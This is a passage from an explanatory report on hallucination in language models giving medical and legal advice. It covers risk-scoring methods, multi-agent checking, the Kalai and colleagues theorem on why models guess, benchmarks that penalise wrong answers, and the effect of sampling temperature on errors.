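- mentions of high-risk drugs such as insulin
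- overconfident assertions

Each kind has a list of words and phrases, and each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The software adds up the weights of the phrases it finds and divides by a term that grows slowly with the length of the answer:

score = sum of weights ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

The division keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they contain more words.

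One of Doshi's test prompts comes from a patient who missed a dose of warfarin the day before. Warfarin thins the blood, and too much of it can cause serious bleeding. Take three invented replies of 60 tokens each. Reply A tells the patient to ring the clinic and gets three details of the drug's history wrong. Reply B is accurate except that it tells the patient to take a double dose today. Reply C gives standard advice, which is to take the usual dose at the usual time and "do not take a double dose". With invented weights of 1 for "warfarin", 3 for "double dose" and 2 for "do not take", the results are:

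| Reply | False claims | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ring the clinic, wrong history | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B: take a double dose | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| C: do not take a double dose | 0 | 6 | 1.17 |

Counting errors ranks reply A as the worst, although its errors are harmless and B's could put the patient in hospital. The risk score correctly rates B as riskier than A, but it rates C as the riskiest, even though C is the only reply with no errors. This happens because the software matches phrases without checking whether the advice is correct.

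The same weakness can also cause the score to miss dangerous advice. A patient with chest tightness might read that such pain "is nearly always muscular", which could keep someone with a heart attack at home. The sentence might still match no phrase on the list and score zero. A reply that omits an urgent warning also scores lower than one that includes it, so a model could improve its score by making the kind of omissions that accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

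Doshi's own results are hard to interpret for this reason. He ran 200 patient-style prompts through three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small language models. The largest used urgent-care language in 33.5% of its answers and the smallest in 0.5%, which makes the largest riskier by his score. But one of the sample prompts describes hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath, and telling that patient to go to the emergency room is good advice, so the largest model may have scored as riskier because it gave such advice more often.

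Doshi also measures how closely each answer's meaning matches the question, to find risky language that has little to do with what the patient asked. This would catch a model that recommends insulin to someone with a headache, but not Reply B, which is entirely relevant.

Doshi acknowledges most of this in the paper. He describes the score as a tool for comparing models, does not claim to detect hallucinations, and warns that phrase matching may overestimate risk in harmless contexts. He also found that scores rose substantially when he changed neutral prompts into ones that invited treatment advice. This finding holds whether or not the answers were correct, and it shows that the wording of a test affects how much risky language appears in the answers.

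The score would be more useful for choosing which answers a clinician checks first. The clinician could then weight each confirmed error by the harm it might do, which would give A a low total, B a high one and C zero. Several studies already judge both content and severity. The sedation researchers graded each fault from minor to major, Draelos and colleagues separated unsafe answers from problematic ones, and OpenAI's HealthBench gives more points to the criteria physicians consider more important. Such grading takes much more expert time than matching phrases.

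### Counting claims in late 2026

Some developers have several copies of a model answer a medical question, criticise each other's answers and agree on a reply, hoping the group will catch individual mistakes. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026), Jang, Joshi and Yu tested this approach with four newer models on three tasks of 200 items each. They checked the explanation that came with every answer, since a clinician may act on the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

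For the medical exam questions, a model grader split each explanation into single factual claims and compared each claim with the case and a human-written explanation. If these neither supported nor refuted a claim, software searched 346,691 passages from medical references, and the grader tried again with the 20 best matches. A claim counted as a contradiction if any of this material refuted it, and as a fabrication if none of it supported or refuted it. The researchers then calculated the share of claims in each explanation that were contradictions or fabrications, and averaged those shares.

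GPT-5.4-mini, working alone, had a hallucination rate of 15.3%, compared with 20.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 29.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Of GPT-5.4-mini's claims, 4.2% contradicted a reference and 11.0% were counted as fabrications because no reference confirmed them. Some of these unconfirmed claims may be true but not covered by the reference material, so Jang and colleagues call the fabrication rate an upper bound. On questions about a patient's discharge notes, which the model was given, GPT-5.4-mini's overall rate was 2.8%.

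Even people found the claims hard to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 of the exam claims and agreed on 64% of them, for a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the graders in the Stanford legal study. The model grader agreed with the two researchers at least as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.55, but that is a low standard. The order of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages because the same grader marked all the models.

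Collaboration usually improved the answers but often did not make the explanations more truthful. The groups beat the single model on the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons. The hallucination rate changed by more than chance would easily explain in 12 of the 36, falling in four and rising in eight. All four decreases were for GPT-5.4-mini. When a panel of three copies of DeepSeek worked with a moderator, contradictions on the exam questions fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims, but fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

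One likely reason is that copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they can agree on the same mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* describes this problem in an earlier audit of six medical systems on 3,600 cases. The results of Jang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Raising the number of copies from three to seven changed little, but when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from Llama's drafts, contradictions fell from 14.8% to 4.4% of claims, about the rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone.

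The researchers also had each model retry the questions where it had gone wrong, giving it a list of its flagged statements and, for the exam items, the passages that contradicted them. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradictions from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama showed no measurable improvement. Some models can therefore use a correction they are given, but the experiment did not test whether correcting one answer improves the answer given to the next patient.

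### Which rates can be compared

| Study | Prompts | Judge | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open audit | 50 questions written to provoke errors | two experts | answers rated problematic, including for incompleteness | 49.6% |
| *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* | questions about weight-loss surgery | the study's rating scale | answers inaccurate or missing key information | 5.4% (human experts 17.3%) |
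| *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* | questions about sedation | the study's severity scale | answers with any confabulation | 95.6% (moderate or worse 2.2%) |
| Kim and colleagues | seven medical tasks | task scoring, with physicians auditing remaining errors | responses with a hallucination that could alter a decision | median 23.4% for general models, 48.7% for medical ones |
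| Doshi | 200 patient-style prompts | phrase matching | risky language, whether or not it is correct | no error rate |
| Jang and colleagues | 200 exam questions | a model grader | claims refuted or unconfirmed | 15.3% for GPT-5.4-mini alone |

Comparisons are safest within a single row, where the prompts, the judge and the definition stay the same. Such comparisons support the claims that general models did better than medical ones on Kim's tasks and that chatbots gave fewer incorrect answers about weight-loss surgery than the experts did.

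Comparing different rows is much riskier. The BMJ Open audit and Kim's study both count whole responses, but the audit used leading questions and marked answers down for omissions. Jang and colleagues report a claim-level rate, which is not comparable with either. Error rates in clinical notes measure a different task, in which the model summarises a record instead of answering from memory.

None of these figures can show whether chatbots have improved since February 2025. To find out, researchers could put Tiller's 50 questions to current models and have experts rate the old and new answers together without knowing which are which.

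## Why models guess, and a benchmark that penalises wrong answers

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could have followed the instruction by answering "I don't know".

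In a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang tried to explain why language models hallucinate. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically hard to avoid, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem, but the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and has less direct evidence.

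### Recognising errors and avoiding them

A model that wrote only true statements would give them much higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. A model whose probabilities do not separate true from false will therefore sometimes write something false. Kalai and colleagues make this argument precise with an imaginary quiz called "Is-It-Valid".

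Half of the quiz items are valid statements, which come up as often as they do in the training text. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely. The model's answer to each item depends on how probable it is that the model would write that statement itself. If the probability is above a cut-off, the answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The theorem links the score on this quiz to the errors that the model writes:

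err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean:

- **err** is the probability that the model writes an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of quiz items that the model labels wrongly.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the cut-off and add up the probabilities that the model gives them. Then add up how often the same statements occur in the training text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

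The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can fail the quiz. One is to label an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes an error it mislabels this way with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that error's share of the quiz.

The model may also label valid statements as errors. Suppose it does this for statements that make up 30% of the training text. Valid statements are only half of the quiz, so this adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, statements below the cut-off also make up 30% of the model's own output. Only a little of that 30% can be valid, because there are |V| valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors, so the model writes errors almost 30% of the time, nearly twice the 15 points added to err_iiv.

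Kalai's birthday makes a good worked example. Suppose a model has never seen it and must name one of 365 dates. There is one valid answer and 364 errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off, so it labels every date an error and gets half the quiz wrong. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives

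err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%.

A model that picks a date at random is in fact wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, a model that always gives it never makes an error. If the training text always states the date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ is 1. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so the theorem does not rule out an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid all errors, but only by departing from the patterns of its training text.

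Pretraining tends to reduce that departure because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that occurs. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its pretraining score. A well-trained model should therefore have a small δ. OpenAI's preprint reprints a GPT-4 chart that fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its share of right answers closely after pretraining and less closely after later training.

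The theorem covers errors with very different causes. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. More reasoning would not have helped a model give Kalai's birthday if the date was missing from its training text.

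### Facts that appear once

Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no rule, so knowing some people's birthdays does not help predict another person's. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate on such facts from the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text.

Their reasoning uses an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, now called the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a tiny training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. The method estimates how likely the next mention is to be of somebody new.

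The estimated chance that the next mention is of someone new is two in ten, because the next mention should be much like the last one. Any of the ten mentions could have come last, and only the two mentions of obscure people would then have introduced someone new, since Einstein and Curie would already have appeared.

A model trained on this text has no information about the new person. If it states a date as readily as the training text does, it will be wrong in 364 cases out of 365. Its overall error rate is then about 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%. Kalai and colleagues use the same percentage in their example, where a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text.

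The once-mentioned facts serve only to estimate how many other facts the text leaves out entirely, and the model's errors are about those missing facts. The model may remember perfectly what the text says about both obscure people.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), depends on a neat trick. Because the training text contains nothing about an unseen person's birthday, the finished model would be exactly the same if somebody chose that birthday by lottery after training ended. No training method can do better than chance on a lottery that has not yet taken place. The full bound is

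err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose question the text answers only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The term with N allows for bad luck in the sample, and it is large unless N is enormous. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For the ten mentions above, the formula guarantees nothing at all, although 20% is still the best estimate.

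The bound is also close to the best a calibrated model can do. The supplement describes a simple method that memorises every answer in the training text and answers other questions at random, and its error rate is at most slightly above sr.

The term 2/|E| matters more for advice than for birthdays. For the tenant who asked how long she had to appeal, there may be only five plausible wrong periods, which would make 2/|E| equal to 0.4. Even if 40% of such rules appear only once, the lower bound on errors is then no higher than zero. A random guess among six periods is right one time in six, whereas a guess at a birthday is almost never right. The formula therefore does not prove that chatbots must get court deadlines wrong, though they still can.

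It also does not explain the fictional cases that lawyers have cited in court. Publications usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, reference lists and other people's work, so few of them should be once-only facts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the fault lies in how the model stores its training text, since a neural network is a less reliable record of titles than a database.

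The argument implies that when facts follow no pattern, training a model on one test case does very little to improve its answers to others. If a developer finds that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for one county court and trains it on the right one, the correction may fix that answer, but the model still has no information about the next county. Collecting more of these failures improves the system one fact at a time, whereas giving it access to the court rules could correct them all at once.

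### Limits of the theorem

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, meaning models straight after pretraining, although some articles have described them as inevitable in general. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, for example, would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a very limited chatbot.

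The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about topics in proportion to how often the text covers them. But real training text contains many falsehoods, and people may well ask a chatbot about obscure topics because little has been written about them. Kalai and colleagues expect both differences from the assumptions to raise the error rate, which is plausible, but they do not prove it.

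Another difficulty is how to define a "fact". *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no semantic notion of truth. The framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The newer theorem mostly avoids this criticism because researchers decide which statements count as errors. But they then have to know which statements are true, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find out.

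Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data. This supports the account of how errors first arise. The chatbots people use have had a great deal of further training, some of it intended to remove those errors, so their error rates depend on that training.

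### Why a test can reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

The usual remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

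q × 1 − (1 − q) × L.

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* article has 3.)

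In the tenant's case, the model gave "30" days a probability of 45%. On an ordinary benchmark, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, answering "30" has an expected score of 0.45 and abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the expected score of answering falls to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and with a penalty of 9 it falls to −4.5. Under either penalty, the same model with the same knowledge should abstain.

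Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may also favour guessing. A "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, while a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" probably belongs in the lower band.

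They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will solve the problem. A developer who adds a test that rewards abstention still has many others that penalise it, and the prominent leaderboards use those. They would rather change the scoring of the tests developers already care about. They also want the instructions to state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric", so that a model can guess when a guess is harmless and abstain when it is not.

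### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

In an experiment in the *Nature* article, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent.

The article reports accuracy and a score with a penalty of 1. The difference between the two is the share of questions answered wrongly:

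| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, which anyone choosing a chatbot for medical or legal questions would probably accept. But all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

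When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which went from 0.18 to 0.30. The safeguard helped even when the stated penalty was zero, because the researchers then had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Accuracy can also understate how much a model knows if the model often abstains. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini almost always guessed and got 20.6% right. When instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

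GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. When it guessed more, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one additional guess in eleven was correct.

However, telling a model about the penalty did not make it careful enough. The four larger models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A hospital that tells its chatbot to answer only when it is 90% certain should not assume that nine out of ten answers will be right.

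To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some sign that an answer is unreliable. One sign is inconsistency between two attempts. Another may come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. OpenAI cites earlier research which found that activations help predict whether an answer is correct. In principle, a developer could use them to distinguish a name that appeared often in the training data, such as Einstein's, from one that rarely did.

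A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person, though. When researchers asked GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave the right university and a title in the right field, but the wrong title. We would expect this kind of answer from a model that had learned a good deal about Kalai but not the dissertation title. A signal based only on whether the name was familiar would not have prevented the error.

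It is unclear how much benchmark scoring contributes to hallucinations in current chatbots. The *Nature* experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. It shows that accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but developers may have other reasons to adopt it. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument, because OpenAI released it while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA.

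Kalai and colleagues concede that stated penalties are somewhat artificial. Real users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. Dividing replies into right, wrong and abstained also ignores the size of an error and has no category for useful hedges, such as "probably 30 days, but check with the clerk".

### A benchmark with a penalty of one

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models answer without search or documents.

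GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases fit the original wording. Artificial Analysis also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Error rates on the benchmark are therefore much higher than a user would see when asking ordinary questions.

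The instructions tell the model to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. They do not state the penalty, so the rubric is not fully open. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect.

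If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four categories, the three main measures are:

accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The paper calls the net score the "Omniscience Index". It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. The paper sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident.

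Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It therefore answered 0.81 × 61% ≈ 49% of all questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. Its accuracy was lower, at 36%, but it answered only about 31% of the questions wrongly.

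The best model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health, so the overall winner could not have been the best choice for both a law firm and a hospital.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original benchmark with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so a lower score does not mean that a model has got worse. The company keeps most of the questions private and reports that models score almost the same on the public and private ones.

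At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. A year earlier, the best model had got nearly a third wrong on an easier set. Closed-book hallucination has become much rarer in the best models, at least on short factual questions of this kind.

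### The same net score with ten times the errors

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the list, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Secondary listings of the benchmark give Fable 68.4% accuracy and a 70.0% hallucination rate, and Argon 48.3% accuracy and a 4.3% hallucination rate.

Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that a model did not get right gives its wrong answers as a share of all questions:

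| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Not right | 31.6% | 51.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Partly right or abstained | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 46.3 | 46.1 |

The net scores are almost identical, but on 1,000 questions Fable would give about 221 wrong answers and Argon about 22.

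Artificial Analysis confirms Fable's accuracy and net score to the nearest whole number, which together imply that Fable answered about 22% of questions wrongly. It also confirms Argon's 4% hallucination rate, which means that Argon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Fable therefore gave at least five times as many wrong answers as Argon. Argon's accuracy of 48.3% comes only from the secondary listings, but it is consistent with the official ranking. Argon is not in the top three, so its net score cannot be higher than Fable's, and with a 4% hallucination rate that limits its accuracy to just under 49%.

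The tie depends on the choice of penalty. Fable gets about 20 percentage points more right than Argon and about 20 points more wrong, so a penalty of 1 cancels the difference almost exactly. Other penalties separate the models sharply:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 41.6 |
| 9 | −130.7 | 28.3 |

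Fable is better for someone who wants ideas and will check each one. Argon is better for a patient who will act on the answer, because a wrong dose can do far more harm than "I don't know". Of the answers that are either right or wrong, about 76% of Fable's and about 96% of Argon's are right. Fable might do better than in the last rows if its instructions stated the larger penalty, since the models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more when the stakes rose.

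The benchmark's net score also gives every wrong answer the same weight. One sample question asks which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 case. On another, the benchmark marks "1.5" incorrect because the software version was "1.5.0". A lawyer might need the county, but such errors would rarely do a client serious harm, and they count as much as a wrong filing deadline.

### What a closed-book test leaves out

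A closed-book test would record a failure or an abstention on the tenant's question even if the same model, with web search, would have found the 30-day limit and answered correctly.

A model with an excellent closed-book score may still search badly or misread what it finds, as the legal tools in the Stanford study did. *AA-Omniscience* cannot detect these failures because it gives models no sources to search or read. Its questions have short answers with one correct value, so it also doesn't measure the unsupported citations and harmful omissions that occur in longer advice.

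Closed-book knowledge still matters when a model can search. *AA-Omniscience* argues that a model needs some background to write a sensible query, for example to recognise what an acronym stands for. It also has to decide when to search. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the original questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, far below GPT-5's. The paper suggests that such a model could work well with search, because it often recognises that it lacks an answer and could look it up. This is plausible, but abstaining in a test without search does not prove that the model would search if it could.

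Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. OpenAI points out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for answering. A tester could measure this in a legal chatbot by including questions that the available documents do not answer and penalising the chatbot for answering anyway.

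## Why the same answer every time can still be wrong

A hospital or law firm testing a chatbot may find that it answers the same question differently on different days. The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token at every step, so the answer should stay the same. This makes the chatbot easier to test and removes errors caused by random sampling. But the most probable answer may be false, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues describe, and then every user gets the same false answer.

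### How temperature changes the choice

A model first computes a score for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, this gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a higher one narrows them. The same result comes from raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to use greedy decoding.

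Suppose a nurse asks a model for a dose and the answer depends on a single token. The model gives one wrong dose a probability of 0.6, the right dose 0.3 and another wrong dose 0.1. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a wrong dose 70% of the time, while greedy decoding gives one every time. If the right dose instead has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong doses have 0.3 and 0.1, sampling gives a wrong dose 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does.

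At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities are squared to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total of 0.46 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The error rates in the two cases are:

| Temperature | Most probable dose is wrong | Most probable dose is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 22% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |

Lowering the temperature favours whichever dose was already ahead. It removes variation between runs but gives the model no new information about the drug.

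Greedy decoding still does better on average if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. Take many questions where the three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the first answer and is right 60% of the time. Sampling picks each answer as often as that answer is right, so its accuracy is

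0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

Greedy decoding's advantage over sampling shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, greedy decoding is right 99% of the time and sampling about 98%.

Greedy decoding also picks the most probable token, which may not express the most probable meaning. Suppose the model that answers the tenant gives "30" a probability of 25%, "thirty" 20% and "60" 35%. The right deadline has a total probability of 45%, but greedy decoding picks "60" because that 45% is split between two spellings.

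### What happened when researchers changed the temperature

In one recent experiment, the temperature made almost no difference. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, gave models the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and asked 12 questions about each. They also made versions of the articles with invented names, numbers and dates, to see whether models read familiar material better. Two models answered at three temperatures, with these shares of right answers:

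| | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, real articles | 69.67% | 69.42% | 68.81% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, invented details | 66.48% | 66.02% | 65.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real articles | 91.67% | 91.61% | 91.00% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, invented details | 88.78% | 88.69% | 88.06% |

Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero (greedy decoding) raised the accuracy of OLMo, a small open model, by a quarter of a percentage point on the real articles, or three questions out of 1,200. It still got 364 wrong. Accuracy falls slightly with each increase in temperature in every row, which would fit a small advantage for greedy decoding, but each figure for OLMo on the real articles is uncertain by more than two points either way. Both models also did about three points worse on the invented versions at every temperature, so greedy decoding did not remove their reliance on familiar material.

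The answers in this test were short and came from a document the model was given, so the test resembles a chatbot answering after it has retrieved the right page. Recalling a long list of facts from memory is harder, and an earlier experiment suggests that temperature matters more for that task.

In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues asked models to complete lists such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". There are only five, so a model that fills all 25 places has to repeat itself or make something up. They classified each item as correct, repeated or invented. As they raised the temperature, Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct facts. Other models showed the same trend.

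Part of the increase in invented facts comes from the test's design, because each repeat that disappears leaves room for something else. The loss of correct facts is stronger evidence against high temperatures. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that random sampling skips facts that the model holds with low confidence. For example, greedy decoding always picks a correct token with a probability of 0.51, but sampling at temperature 1 misses it 49% of the time.

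Modern chatbots rarely get stuck in loops, and their makers do not usually force them to list 25 colours. The benchmark *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers with citations, which are closer to ordinary advice. It reports that hallucination rates were "largely stable across temperature settings".

A lower temperature helps when the right answer is already the most probable one but the model sometimes samples another, as can happen when it copies a dose from a document. A developer can find these cases by asking each test question 20 times at temperature 1. If the right answer appears 14 times and a wrong one six times, greedy decoding will probably fix the problem. If the wrong answer appears 14 times, the developer needs to change the documents, the instructions or the model.

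### When the first word commits the model

Some errors arise because the model states its answer before doing the work needed to find it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the main models behind ChatGPT. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator from a certain state had attended a certain university, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

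Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and checking whether a large number is prime takes more than that. The first word was therefore often a guess, and the model then wrote an explanation to match it.

When asked whether 9,677 was prime, GPT-4 said no and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685. When the researchers asked it in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no. On average across the three groups of questions, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had the information to reject the claims they recognised as false, but had still written them to support the first word of their answers.

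Changing the temperature hardly helped. GPT-3.5 got 60% of the questions wrong with greedy decoding and between 58% and 59% wrong at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. GPT-4's error rate went from 83% to about 82%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rates to 9.4% and 3.9%. With that prompt, the models worked through the problem before committing to an answer.

These error rates do not describe ordinary questions, because every number in the test was prime and no matching senator existed. A model that habitually answered "No" would fail the entire first group and pass the entire second. Many newer models also reason before they reply, but they still build on whatever they have already written, including mistakes in their reasoning. In the step-by-step version of the test, 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when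 asked about it separately.

### Why temperature zero may not repeat

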